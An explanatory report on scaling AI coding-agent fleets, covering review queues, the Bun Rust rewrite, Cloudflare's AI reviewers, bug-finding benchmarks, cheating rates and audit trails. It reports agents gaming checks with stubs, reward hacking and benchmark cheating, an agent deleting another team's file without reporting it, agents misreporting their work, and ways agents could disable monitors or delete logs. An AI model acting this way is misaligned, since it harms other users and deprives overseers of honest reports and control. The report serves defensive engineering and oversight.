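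If 0.4% of tool calls are wrongly blocked, a fleet running a thousand sessions a day would have about 180 wrong blocks a day, assuming each session makes 45.6 calls, the average for GitHub's cloud agent. In most cases, the agent would only have to try again.

Auto mode checks the agent's actions but not the quality of its code. It may also lengthen the review queue. Anthropic reports that business customers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests, though they may also be the keenest users. If arrivals rose by 25%, from nine to 11.25 a day, at the team that can review 12 pull requests a day, the average time for a pull request to wait and be reviewed would rise from a third of a day to one and a third days.

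### Running fewer agents

The most direct response is to produce no more code than people can check. Osmani (2026) argues in *The Orchestration Tax is You* that the right number of agents is the number whose work a developer can properly review, which for most people is "a low single digit". He recommends assigning separate, well-defined tasks to cloud agents, reviewing several results in one sitting, and giving hard problems undivided attention.

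An orchestrator can enforce such a limit through backpressure, where a full queue slows down whatever feeds it. For instance, it could hold back new tasks while three pull requests are waiting for review. This keeps the queue short without requiring reviewers to read faster or skip anything, and the only loss is the work that the idle agents would have done. However, Osmani's number comes from his own experience, and a company with many reviewers can run far more agents in total.

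Limiting a company's own agents doesn't reduce the code that other people's agents submit, so open-source projects have started to restrict who can submit changes. Treude and Baltes reviewed 50 documents on alternatives to today's pull requests and found that projects had adopted restriction more often than any other response. The terminal program Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from people whom no maintainer has vouched for, and the web browser Ladybird accepts code only from its maintainers. These restrictions protect reviewers' time but also shut out newcomers who might have become maintainers.

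Having fewer pull requests also doesn't guarantee careful reviews. A reviewer with plenty of time can still approve a change after a glance.

### Making changes smaller

Small changes are easier to understand than large ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites studies in which larger agent-written changes were merged less often, and one in which the share of useful review comments fell as a change touched more files. Harder tasks tend to need larger changes, so size may not be the only cause.

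Making changes more similar in size also shortens the queue. If every review took the same time, the average time to get a change reviewed at 11 arrivals a day would fall from a full day to just over half a day, because no change would have to wait behind a very long review.

But splitting a change doesn't reduce the amount of code, and reviewers have to remind themselves of the background each time. If one 40-minute review became four 15-minute reviews, the same work would take an hour, and the team could review only two-thirds as much code in the same time.

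Reviewers of small changes can also miss problems that involve the rest of the program. If four people each review a quarter of a feature, for example, perhaps none of them will check that the quarters work together. Farrag studied 92,042 comments on agent pull requests and found that 6.5% mentioned existing code outside the change, such as a function the agent should have used. The true share is probably higher, because the method misses many of these references.

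### Reviewing the riskiest changes

A team can also have people review only some changes. Suppose 20 pull requests arrive each day, more than the team can review, but automatic checks are enough for 12 of them. People would finish reviewing each of the other eight a quarter of a day after it arrived, on average. The saving may be smaller than this, because people would be reviewing the riskiest changes, which usually take longest. If each took 50% longer than average, the team could review only eight a day and would be back at its limit.

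Fourteen of Treude and Baltes's 50 documents describe ranking code changes by risk, but none includes a test of whether this improves review. Agarwal and colleagues propose, based on the articles and threads they studied, that ranking by risk shortens waiting and that requiring someone to review everything lengthens it.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) goes further and argues that agents should take over the checking. Its best point is that when overloaded people are required to review code, the process looks safe but little gets checked. How much of the checking agents can safely take over depends on how well they review code.

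It is hard to tell which changes are safe to merge without review. Many projects already seem to decide by type of change. Among projects that merged some changes without review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' changes to tests had no human review, compared with 25% of their bug fixes. But a weakened test affects every agent's work, so the type of change is a poor guide to risk. Size is a poor guide too, since a one-line change to a permission can do more damage than a thousand lines of documentation. A team can check its judgment by having someone review a random sample of the changes it considered safe.

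### Reviewing plans and results

The last option is for people to check the specification and a demonstration instead of the code. The specification is a written description of what the program should do, and a person checks it before an agent starts. Afterwards the person checks the demonstration, which can be a passing test, a screenshot or the running program. Osmani has agents produce this evidence for the routine parts so that people can spend their time on the rest.

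Catching a misunderstanding in a one-page plan takes much less work than finding it in 2,000 lines of code. People reject 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they do engage with them. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that a clear specification leads agents to write less code with fewer defects, which would leave less to review.

There is little practical experience to go on. Six of Treude and Baltes's documents propose reviewing the instructions given to an agent, and four of those propose doing so instead of reviewing the code. Zed, which makes a code editor, has moved review into conversations with agents for a product called Delta. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes in Delta. Reviewers can still read the code and ask the agent to explain it. Treude and Baltes plan an experiment to compare how many defects people find with the code alone, with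 the prompt, with a short summary, and with the full record of the agent's session.

A demonstration covers only the cases someone thought to show. In Xia and colleagues' cache example, a demonstration that checked only the database would have missed the outdated price. Agarwal and colleagues add that people who check only the purpose of a change gradually stop understanding how the program works. They may notice this only when something breaks and the agent can't fix it.

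## How far can tests and AI reviewers replace human review?

Some changes are too large for anyone to read in full. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner merged one that added just over a million lines to Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Agents had written the code in 11 days, and Sumner relied mainly on tests and other agents to check it.

### The Bun rewrite

Bun was 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when the program no longer needs it. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) lists crashes and leaks caused by mistakes in doing this. Rust releases memory automatically, and its compiler rejects most code that would use memory after releasing it. The account isn't neutral, because Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. But it is unusually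 open about what went wrong.

The work went in stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to translate common Zig patterns into Rust, and Claude wrote the rules down in a guide. Agents then worked out how long each piece of data should stay in memory.
2. As a trial, agents translated three of the 1,448 files.
3. They translated the rest, staying as close to the original as possible.
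4. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, and agents fixed them one package at a time.
5. They got Bun to start, then got each of its commands to run, and then worked through the failing tests.

Throughout, one agent wrote each change, two others reviewed it and another applied their corrections. Sumner calls this adversarial review. The reviewers start with an empty conversation and see the change but none of the author's reasoning. Their instructions are to assume the code is wrong and find out why. Sumner separates writing from reviewing because an agent, like a person, leans towards accepting code it has just written.

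In one case, an agent's Rust code passed a block of memory to a library that would need it a moment later. Rust would have freed the memory immediately, so the library would have used it after it was freed and then freed it again. The code compiled and looked reasonable, but a reviewer spotted the problem.

It took a few attempts to get 64 agents working at once. About two minutes into the full translation, agents sharing one folder began to undo each other's work. One ran `git stash`, which sets aside uncommitted changes, and another ran `git stash pop`, which brings them back. Then an agent ran `git reset --hard`, which deletes them. Giving every agent its own worktree, a separate copy of the files, would have prevented this, but Bun's repository is so large that the copies would have filled the disk. Sumner settled for four worktrees and told the agents to use no Git command except to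 commit a specific file. At the peak, 16 agents worked in each worktree, and together the 64 wrote about 1,300 lines a minute.

Later, when Sumner asked for all the packages to compile, agents replaced broken functions with stubs, which compile but don't do what the functions were supposed to do. They also wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that took a paragraph to justify, and a few hours later both habits had stopped.

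Running the tests also caused trouble, because some write gigabytes to disk or start about 10,000 processes. Sumner limited their memory and processor time, but the machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

An existing test suite made the project possible. Bun's tests are written in TypeScript and check the finished program from outside, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests that make nearly 1.4 million checks. Two days after the first CI run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Before merging the rewrite, Sumner waited until every test passed on all six platforms and checked that the tests were really running and that agents hadn't skipped any.

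The tokens would have cost about $165,000 at list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

### What got past the checks

By early July, the team knew of 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced, and had fixed them all. Every one had got past the test suite and the AI reviewers. Sumner describes four:

- Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, but Rust's `debug_assert!` disappears from release builds, along with anything inside it. One such line did necessary work, so a feature for reloading web pages broke in the version that users get.
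- The old code ignored a stray byte at the end of some text, while the new code crashed.
- An agent had left a placeholder value in the code that stores long filenames. It cut the maximum from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit.
- The code that colours Bun's output also changed the text it was colouring, so the package name `oxfmt` appeared as `oxfmtr`.

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. Such differences are hard to catch for a reviewer whose main job is to compare the new code with the old. The placeholder is more worrying, because its own comment described it as a temporary stand-in.

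After the merge, Anthropic's security review tool went through the code 11 times. Sumner's team dealt with the findings, but Sumner doesn't report how many there were or how serious they were. The team also began fuzzing Bun's parsers, which read code and data files. After 100 billion runs, the fuzzing had led to about 15 pull requests, which people review.

The new version does, however, fix 128 bugs that users can reproduce in the old one. The count of 19 may rise, because when Sumner published it, the Rust version was available only as a preview and inside a few products, including Claude Code.

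Sumner still spent much of the 11 days reading the agents' output, and when something was wrong, changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Sumner also read a lot of the Rust next to the original Zig, partly to check whether the AI reviewers were catching the differences.

A translation also has an advantage over most work because the old program defines what the new one should do. In Anthropic's C compiler project, test suites and GCC served a similar purpose. An agent adding a new feature has no old version to match, so somebody has to write the tests.

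### Cloudflare's reviewers

The network company Cloudflare uses AI reviewers for everyday changes. Its engineers first tried several existing AI review tools, which worked fairly well but weren't flexible enough for a company of its size. They then gave a model the changed lines and asked it to find bugs, which produced a flood of vague suggestions and reports of errors that didn't exist. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes the system that replaced this. When an engineer opens a merge request, as GitLab calls a pull request, it runs as part of CI:

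1. Ordinary code removes files that aren't worth reviewing, such as lists of package versions and most generated code.
2. It assigns a risk level. A change of up to ten lines normally gets one general reviewer. A change of more than 100 lines, or one to a file whose name suggests security, gets the full set.
3. A coordinator agent starts the reviewers. There are up to seven, covering security, performance, code quality, documentation, releases, company rules, and whether the instructions for coding agents are up to date.
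4. Each reviewer works in its own session and marks its findings as critical, a warning or a suggestion. Its prompt also lists what to ignore, such as risks that depend on unlikely conditions.
5. The coordinator merges duplicates and drops findings that look speculative or wrong. If it isn't sure, it reads the source code.
6. It approves the change if there are only suggestions or minor warnings. Several warnings that point to a wider risk make it withdraw any earlier approval, and a critical finding blocks the merge.
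7. If a person comments "break glass", the system approves the change whatever the reviewers found.

When the engineer pushes a fix, the system reviews the change again, using its earlier findings. If the engineer has replied "won't fix" to a finding, the system treats that finding as settled. A stalled reviewer could delay a merge, so most reviewers have a five-minute time limit. If a model is overloaded, the system switches to an older one.

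Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system ran 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests. The median review took 3 minutes and 39 seconds. The average review cost $1.19, or about $3.25 per merge request and $156,000 for the month. Reviews cost 20 cents each at the lowest risk level and $1.68 at the highest.

Cloudflare counts 159,103 findings, or about 1.2 per review, though its breakdown by reviewer adds up to only 145,207. About 7,400 of the findings in that breakdown were critical. By Cloudflare's figures, 8.6% of the code quality reviewer's findings were critical, although Cloudflare writes that the security reviewer had the highest share, at 4%.

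Engineers used "break glass" 288 times, or in 0.6% of merge requests, a number Cloudflare is proud of. We can't treat this as the false alarm rate, because most merge requests presumably had no critical finding to override. Engineers can also dismiss a mistaken finding with a reply, or make a needless change because that is quicker than arguing. And some of the 288 may have been urgent fixes that couldn't wait for any review. The share of blocks that were mistaken would be a better measure, but Cloudflare doesn't give it, or any figure for the bugs its reviewers missed.

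Cloudflare doesn't consider the system a replacement for human review. It reports that the AI reviewers struggle to judge whether a change suits the overall design or will break other systems, and to spot bugs that depend on timing.

### How many real bugs do AI reviewers find?

Measuring how well AI reviewers find bugs requires code changes with confirmed bugs. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, collected 1,000 such changes from the history of 98 open-source projects. In half of them, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge. In the other half, the bug was merged and someone reported it later. An AI reviewer received each change without being told that it contained a bug, and three models judged whether any of its first five comments identified the problem.

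| Reviewing model | Found, of bugs caught before merging | Found, of bugs that got through | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | $1.22 |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | $0.13 |

Across both halves, the best result rose from 47.7% with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February, to 71.9% with Claude Opus 5 in July. Newer models are now available and may do better.

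An AI reviewer is much more useful if it finds bugs that people miss, and Claude Opus 5 found nearly two-thirds of those in the benchmark. Yang and colleagues calculate that people and this model together would catch 82.1% of all the bugs, against 50% for people alone. However, the 50% is a result of how they built the benchmark, and the benchmark excludes bugs that nobody has ever noticed.

A second benchmark seems much less encouraging. In November 2026, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *CR-Bench-v2*, reported that the best of nine systems found only about a third of 174 known bugs. But they tested older models, and all their bugs had got past review. One of their two best systems used GPT-5 mini and found 33.7%, almost exactly what the same model scored on that kind of bug in Yang and colleagues' test. So the two studies mostly agree, and much of the apparent gap is due to better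 models. (A third benchmark, *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), found that tools such as Claude Code and Codex raised about 40% of the issues that human reviewers had raised.)

When Yang and colleagues repeated their test on 800 changes from two very large private repositories at one company, performance fell by up to 25.5%. In the open-source projects, 46.1% of the bugs were visible in the changed lines, compared with 22.8% in the company's repositories. Finding the rest required knowledge of other files, the project, or how the program behaves when it runs. AI reviewers also found fewer bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed several kinds of file.

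The reviewers usually looked in the right place but often missed the bug. They opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. They spent most of their time reading and searching, and ran code in 8% of their steps.

Some trusted the author too much. In one change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition didn't do what the author had described in both the change description and a code comment, but every model endorsed it. In a fleet, an agent writes the code, the comment and the description, so all three can contain the same mistake. Sumner's reviewers avoided part of this problem because they never saw the author's reasoning. A reviewer still needs to know the purpose of a change, so it makes sense to give it the original request instead of the author's summary.

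### False alarms and security bugs

No study here gives a true false alarm rate for current models. The closest measure is Pereira and colleagues' count of how many comments were useful, whether or not they identified the known bug. They found that 78% of the comments from Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, were useful, but it found only 8.1% of the bugs. A team that asked its developers whether they liked the comments could easily conclude that this reviewer was working well.

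Even experts disagree about which comments are useful. When three developers rated the same 60 comments, agreement between pairs ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is complete agreement.

The number of review comments is a problem for a fleet even if most of them are sound. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per change in Yang and colleagues' test. At Stripe's rate of 260 agent pull requests a day, that would be more than 1,600 comments a day. Sumner gave comments to another agent to act on, which risks needless changes. Cloudflare has its coordinator discard many comments, at the risk of losing a real bug.

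Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which AI comments drew expert reviewers' attention to minor problems. The experts found more of these problems, but they didn't find more high-severity bugs or finish sooner.

Security is the biggest gap in the evidence. Most of the bugs in Pereira and colleagues' benchmark are logic errors, and Yang and colleagues don't give a separate rate for vulnerabilities. Cloudflare's security reviewer made 484 critical findings in a month, but nobody has published how many were real or how many vulnerabilities it missed.

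### Is it better to use a different model?

It seems sensible to have one company's model check another's work, since two copies of the same model may share a blind spot. The evidence for this is thin. Yang and colleagues tested a related idea, which was to collect several independent reviews of a change and have an agent combine them:

| Method | Bugs found in the first five comments | Average cost |
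|---|---|---|
| One review by GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3% | $1.77 |
| Three reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, combined | 60.8% | $6.31 |
| Three reviews by three different models, combined | 59.8% | $6.24 |
| Five reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, combined | 62.0% | $9.77 |
| One review, with a prompt asking for more findings | 62.7% | $1.59 |

Three different models did no better than one model used three times, and neither did much better than a single review. If each review had missed bugs independently, three of them should have found

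1 − (1 − 0.573)^3 ≈ 92%.

The actual figure was about 60%, so the reviews must mostly have missed the same bugs, though the agent that combined them may also have dropped some correct findings. This held even when the reviews came from different models, which suggests that some bugs are hard to see from the code. A second reviewer therefore adds less protection than it appears to, including in Bun's setup of two reviewers per change.

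Asking for more findings was the cheapest improvement, though it made almost no difference to Claude Opus 5, which already wrote longer reviews.

This evidence doesn't show whether a model is worse at reviewing its own code. The changes in the benchmark date from 2015 to 2026, so people must have written most of them. A proper test would have several models write code and then review both their own and each other's. No one has done that yet, but Sumner's approach of using the same model in a fresh conversation has at least caught real bugs.

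### Passing the test without doing the work

A test checks a few examples of what someone wants. Suppose one test requires an invoice for three items to total $60. An agent can make CI pass by correcting the addition, but also by writing code that returns 60 whenever it sees those three items, or by changing the test.

This is called reward hacking. The agents that stubbed out Bun's functions did a mild version of it, since the stubs met Sumner's request for code that compiled. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn this in training, where passing a check earns a reward whether or not the model did the task.

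Cheating is common in tests of single agents. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes an audit by Cursor of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. The model Cursor used as its auditor classified 63% of the successful attempts as cases where the agent had looked up a known solution. A company might not mind if an agent copied a correct fix from elsewhere, but a benchmark score earned this way exaggerates what the agent can do alone.

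A few precautions make tests harder to game. An orchestrator can keep some tests where the agent writing the code can't read them, so that code written to fit particular examples fails. It can also compare the number of tests that ran with the number in the previous run, and send any change to an existing test to a person for review.

Another agent can also check the finished code for cheating. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found in *EvilGenie* that a model detected clear cheating very well, and that hidden tests added little. Their agents ran on 2025 models, and newer models may cheat in ways harder to recognise.

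### What a cheating rate means for 1,000 tasks

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and going somewhere the agent shouldn't.

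The percentages below come from the tracker, some of them as reported in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The last column applies them to a fleet doing 1,000 such tasks.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Expected in 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 41 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 80 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 509 |
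| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 628 |

Agents would probably cheat less often on a company's own backlog than they did in these tests, because Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios to find out whether an agent would cheat when it could. Gray Swan calls the tasks ordinary, and some resemble routine chores, but many real tasks offer no useful way to cheat. If one in 20 offered a way, the expected number of cheating cases in 1,000 tasks would be 0.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 31 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan argues that agents get such chances many times a day. If so, the numbers in the table may be close to what a company would see.

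The rates also depend heavily on the test. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports results from CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on CheatBench, 11%, and Grok's was 78%. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5.5's rate was 4.1%. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, thinks an instruction such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating.

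An average can also hide cheating that is concentrated in one kind of task. A model that cheated in 20% of its runs on one scenario, and never on the other 24, would have an average cheating rate of 0.8%. If a fleet worked mainly on that kind of task, its rate could approach 20%.

Some cheating also involves no code changes, so a code reviewer can't find it. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared build cache. It did so by deleting a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

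### What tests can settle

A passing test shows that the program worked on the inputs someone tried. A few tools can establish more. Rust's compiler, for example, rules out whole kinds of memory error for every possible input, except in code marked "unsafe". That code makes up about 4% of Bun's Rust code. Neither tests nor compilers can establish whether the requested change was the right one to ask for.

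| Question | What automatic checks can establish | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new version behave like the old one? | That both give the same results on the inputs tried | Whether those inputs resemble real use, and which old quirks matter |
| Does it handle memory safely? | For safe Rust, that whole kinds of error can't occur; for the rest, that tests and fuzzing found none | How much unsafe code to accept |
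| Is it fast enough? | How long it takes on a given machine and workload | What is fast enough, and what is worth giving up for it |
| Is it secure? | That known attacks fail | Which attackers to expect, and how much risk to take |
| Will it break other systems? | That the systems included in the tests still work | Whether the tests include every system that depends on it |
| Will it be easy to change later? | Its size, and how much of it is repeated | Whether the design makes sense |
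| Does it do what the customer needs? | That agreed examples work | Whether the examples, and the request, were right |

AI reviewers can help with several of the questions in the last column. Yang and colleagues found that people were better than AI reviewers at noticing that code would be hard to maintain, but worse at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. A team short of reviewers could therefore ask people to concentrate on the design and leave more of the work of looking for bugs to agents.

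The harm from an AI reviewer's mistakes depends on what the reviewer is allowed to do. Wrongly blocking a change wastes someone's time, but a bug gets merged if the reviewer wrongly approves a change that nobody else will read. Pereira and colleagues advise against letting AI reviewers decide what gets merged, and Yang and colleagues would allow it only for narrow changes where a mistake would do little harm.

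Suppose, for illustration, that tests missed a bug in 10% of Stripe's 260 daily agent pull requests. A reviewer that found 71.9% of these 26 bugs would catch about 19 a day and miss seven.

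## How can an organisation reconstruct what each agent did?

Some bugs that tests and reviewers miss will reach users, and someone will have to find out where they came from. An investigator can ask a human author what happened, but an agent's session has usually ended by then, and its machine may be gone. Rerunning the task may not help either, because agents can act differently when given the same prompt twice (Australian Signals Directorate, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, 2026). The organisation therefore depends on its audit trail, the records it can use to reconstruct an agent's actions, inputs and authority.

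### Tracing a faulty line

Suppose an online shop has charged some customers twice. The cause is the line `max_retries = 5`, which makes the shop's program send a payment again whenever the payment service is slow to answer. The investigator wants to know which agent wrote the line, on whose instruction, after reading what, with which permissions, and who approved it. Each part of the question needs its own fields:

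| Question | Field | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent wrote it? | Commit | `9f3c2a1`, which the orchestrator linked to session 4821 |
| | Session | 4821, which ran for 21 minutes on the night of 14 October |
| | Model and prompt versions | The exact model release, and version 37 of the company's standing instructions |
| On whose instruction? | Task | "Stop checkout failing when the payment service is slow" |
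| | Parent agent | Session 4790, a planner |
| | Requester | Dana, who gave the planner a ticket about failed checkouts |
| After reading what? | Inputs | Six source files and the payment service's README, each with a fingerprint of its contents |
| What did it do? | Tool calls | 41, including the edit and a run of 212 tests, all of which passed |
| With which permissions? | Token used | The token's ID, with permission to write code in one repository for an hour |
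| Who approved it? | Approval | Sam, for commit `9f3c2a1`, three minutes after opening the pull request |

The investigator starts with `git blame`, a command that shows which commit last changed each line, and follows the commit to the session. The mistake came from an outdated README among the session's inputs. It says that it is safe to send a payment request twice, which was true until the payment service changed in September. No test sent the same payment twice, and Sam approved the change quickly.

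The shop can now correct the README, add the missing test, and search for every other session that read the same version of the README. If it finds 14, and two of them added similar retries elsewhere, the shop can fix those retries before they charge anyone twice. Searches like this are a big reason to keep a fleet's records in one consistent format.

The record needs a fingerprint of what the agent read, and preferably a copy, because a file name or web address leads only to whatever is there now. In the November attack on thousands of GitHub repositories, the attackers restored the original files afterwards, so an investigator with only a file name would have opened the clean version. The approval also has to name a commit, because an agent may push more changes after someone approves.

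The orchestrator should write these records, not the agent, because agents sometimes misreport what they did. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, plots incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it overstepped. Investigators can use an agent's closing summary to decide where to look, but not as evidence of what it did.

### Where ordinary records fall short

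Git stores an author's name with every commit, but it takes the name from settings that anyone using the machine can change. An agent that runs with a developer's settings commits under that developer's name. Some teams also squash each pull request into a single commit, which can put the work of several sessions under one name. A cryptographic signature on the commit is harder to fake, but it identifies the agent only if the agent has its own key.

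Agents that share a key look like one account in other services' logs. Even with separate keys, a hijacked agent's request can look like any other authorised one, as Anthropic warns. The request looks suspicious only when compared with the agent's task and what the agent had just read, so the record needs to include both.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar case with a hypothetical purchasing agent. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments with the agent's permissions. The audit logs look legitimate, which delays detection.

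Logs can also disappear. If a sandbox keeps its logs on its own disk, deleting the sandbox deletes them. In another of the agencies' examples, someone asks an agent to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs, and that a person approve any request to delete them.

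Git does not record some events. Sarkar notes that when two agents race to finish a task, the pull request history shows only the winner. If an agent tries to claim a task and is refused, it leaves no commit. An investigator would need the orchestrator's records of failed and abandoned tasks to find out why a fleet wasted a night's work.

### How attribution settings distort public counts

Outsiders have an even harder time, because they can count only work marked as an agent's. Amplifying's *Cursor*, a page in its tracker of agent activity, shows how much this depends on the vendor's settings. Cursor's background agents mark their work, but changes that a developer makes with the agent in Cursor's editor appear under the developer's name, so the tracker misses them.

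Cursor began marking this work in early 2026, and almost no commits were marked before February. The count then rose steeply, which Amplifying attributes to the new marks rather than a sudden change in use. By late August it was about 428,000 commits a week. Counts based on declared marks can also differ by 30–40% between measurements when they run to several million.

A jump in an agent's public activity may therefore mean only that its vendor changed a default setting. Comparisons between products are also misleading if one product marks all its work and another marks only its cloud agents' work. A company can avoid these errors in its own figures by counting sessions in its orchestrator.

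### Making tampering visible

Keeping logs outside the sandbox stops an agent from editing them directly, but an intruder or a dishonest administrator might still do so. A hash chain makes such edits detectable. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and even a one-character change to the data produces a different hash. Each record's hash also covers the hash of the record before it:

h_i = H(r_i, h_(i−1))

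Here r_i is the i-th record, h_i is its hash, and H is the hash function. If someone changes record 17 to hide that session 4821 read the README, the record no longer matches its hash. Correcting that hash makes record 18's hash wrong, and so on to the end of the log.

Someone who can write to the log could recompute all the later hashes. To prevent this, a separate program signs the records with a private key that the agent can't reach. Only the holder of that key can make new signatures, which anyone can check with the matching public key.

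Tracekit Box, Ghosh's microVM system described earlier, works this way, with its signer running outside the microVM. The system puts each job's hash chain inside a Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one is left. Proving that one record belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 other hashes. At the end of a job, the system exports the records as one file that anyone can verify offline. The file from the demonstration job has 102 signed records, 46 of which are decisions about whether to allow an action.

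If the system can't save a record that it must keep, it stops the microVM and counts the gap. If it refuses more than 20 connections a second, it records only a total for the rest, so an agent can't bury an important record under millions of trivial ones.

A valid file shows that nobody altered the records after signing, provided that the signing key is safe. As Ghosh says, it doesn't show that the job was correct or harmless. It also doesn't show everything the agent did. Programs started by a command inside the microVM leave no record of their own unless they do something that crosses the microVM's boundary, such as opening a connection. For most encrypted sites, the record shows where the agent connected but not what it sent.

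Signing also preserves false information. If someone used Dana's stolen password to start the planner, the log will contain a validly signed record that Dana asked for the change.

The owner of the signing key can still rewrite the whole log and sign it again, or drop the last few records, since a shorter chain is also valid. A witness can expose such changes by regularly signing the latest hash and keeping a copy on a separate machine, ideally under someone else's control. In Tracekit Box's simplest setup, another program under the same user account on the host could reach the signing key. Ghosh recommends giving the signer its own account and putting a witness on another host.

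### What endpoint security can't see

Many companies monitor their computers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which looks for suspicious activity by programs. Corporate security teams evaluating Claude Cowork asked Anthropic why their EDR couldn't monitor activity inside it. The virtual machine that contained Claude also kept the EDR out. From the host, the EDR could detect that a virtual machine was running, but not which files Claude opened or which programs it started.

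As a partial remedy, Anthropic lets administrators export event logs in a standard format called OTLP. The company says this isn't live monitoring, because administrators retrieve the logs after the fact. They could use the logs to help explain a leak, but not to stop one in progress.

Claude Cowork runs on a user's desktop, but EDR on the host of a fleet's microVMs would also be unable to see inside them. A monitor installed inside each microVM would see every program, but an agent that took over the machine's kernel could switch the monitor off or feed it false data. A monitor at the microVM's boundary is safer from the agent but misses what happens inside. The six-agency guidance recommends several independent monitors, so that the company can check one against another.

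The agent's main loop is another useful place to keep records. A loop that runs outside the sandbox can record each command before it runs, though not everything a script does afterwards. Anthropic moved Cowork's loop out of the virtual machine, where commands still run, because any failure to start the machine had made the product unusable.

### Should an agent have its own identity?

In the example, the payment change could appear in GitHub's log under Dana's account or under an account for session 4821. The choice of account also affects what the agent is allowed to do.

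The case for inheriting the user's identity is that it's simple and sets a familiar limit. The agent can't do anything that Dana couldn't, the company's existing access rules apply, and a named person is responsible. An agent with its own, more powerful account can become what security engineers call a confused deputy, which carries out requests from people who don't have permission to do those things themselves.

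However, an agent using Dana's identity can do far more than this task needs. If Dana starts 50 agents, nobody can tell from a log under Dana's name which agent acted, or whether Dana did, and blocking a faulty agent may mean locking Dana out. Some agents also have no obvious user, such as those that start automatically when someone opens an issue.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners favour separate identities. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released the guidance on 1 May with five other agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. They recommend that:

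- each agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificates
- the organisation keep a registry of approved agents and regularly compare it with the agents actually running
- systems refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry
- agents not pass on their access without an expiry time and a record of who granted what to whom

This is expert advice, and the agencies don't report tests of how well it works for fleets. They also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which is hard to reconcile with using a fleet to edit a payments company's code.

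The two positions can be combined in a token that names both the agent and the person it is acting for, and permits only actions that both are allowed to take. GitHub's log would then show "session 4821 for Dana", and the company could revoke that session's access without affecting Dana's. Anthropic thinks the eventual answer may be a blend like this. It seems the better choice for a fleet, because an investigator needs both names.

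The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) hasn't yet settled how organisations should trace agents' actions. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) consists mostly of questions. They include whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, how an organisation can tie an agent's action to a person's authorisation so that neither can later be denied, and how agents can log their actions in a way that prevents tampering.

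Booth and colleagues propose to build on existing standards, including OAuth, which many services use to grant limited access, and SPIFFE, which gives each running program a cryptographic identity. The project may use software development as one of its test cases, but the first phase leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources. This would exclude a stranger's agent that submits a pull request to an open-source project.

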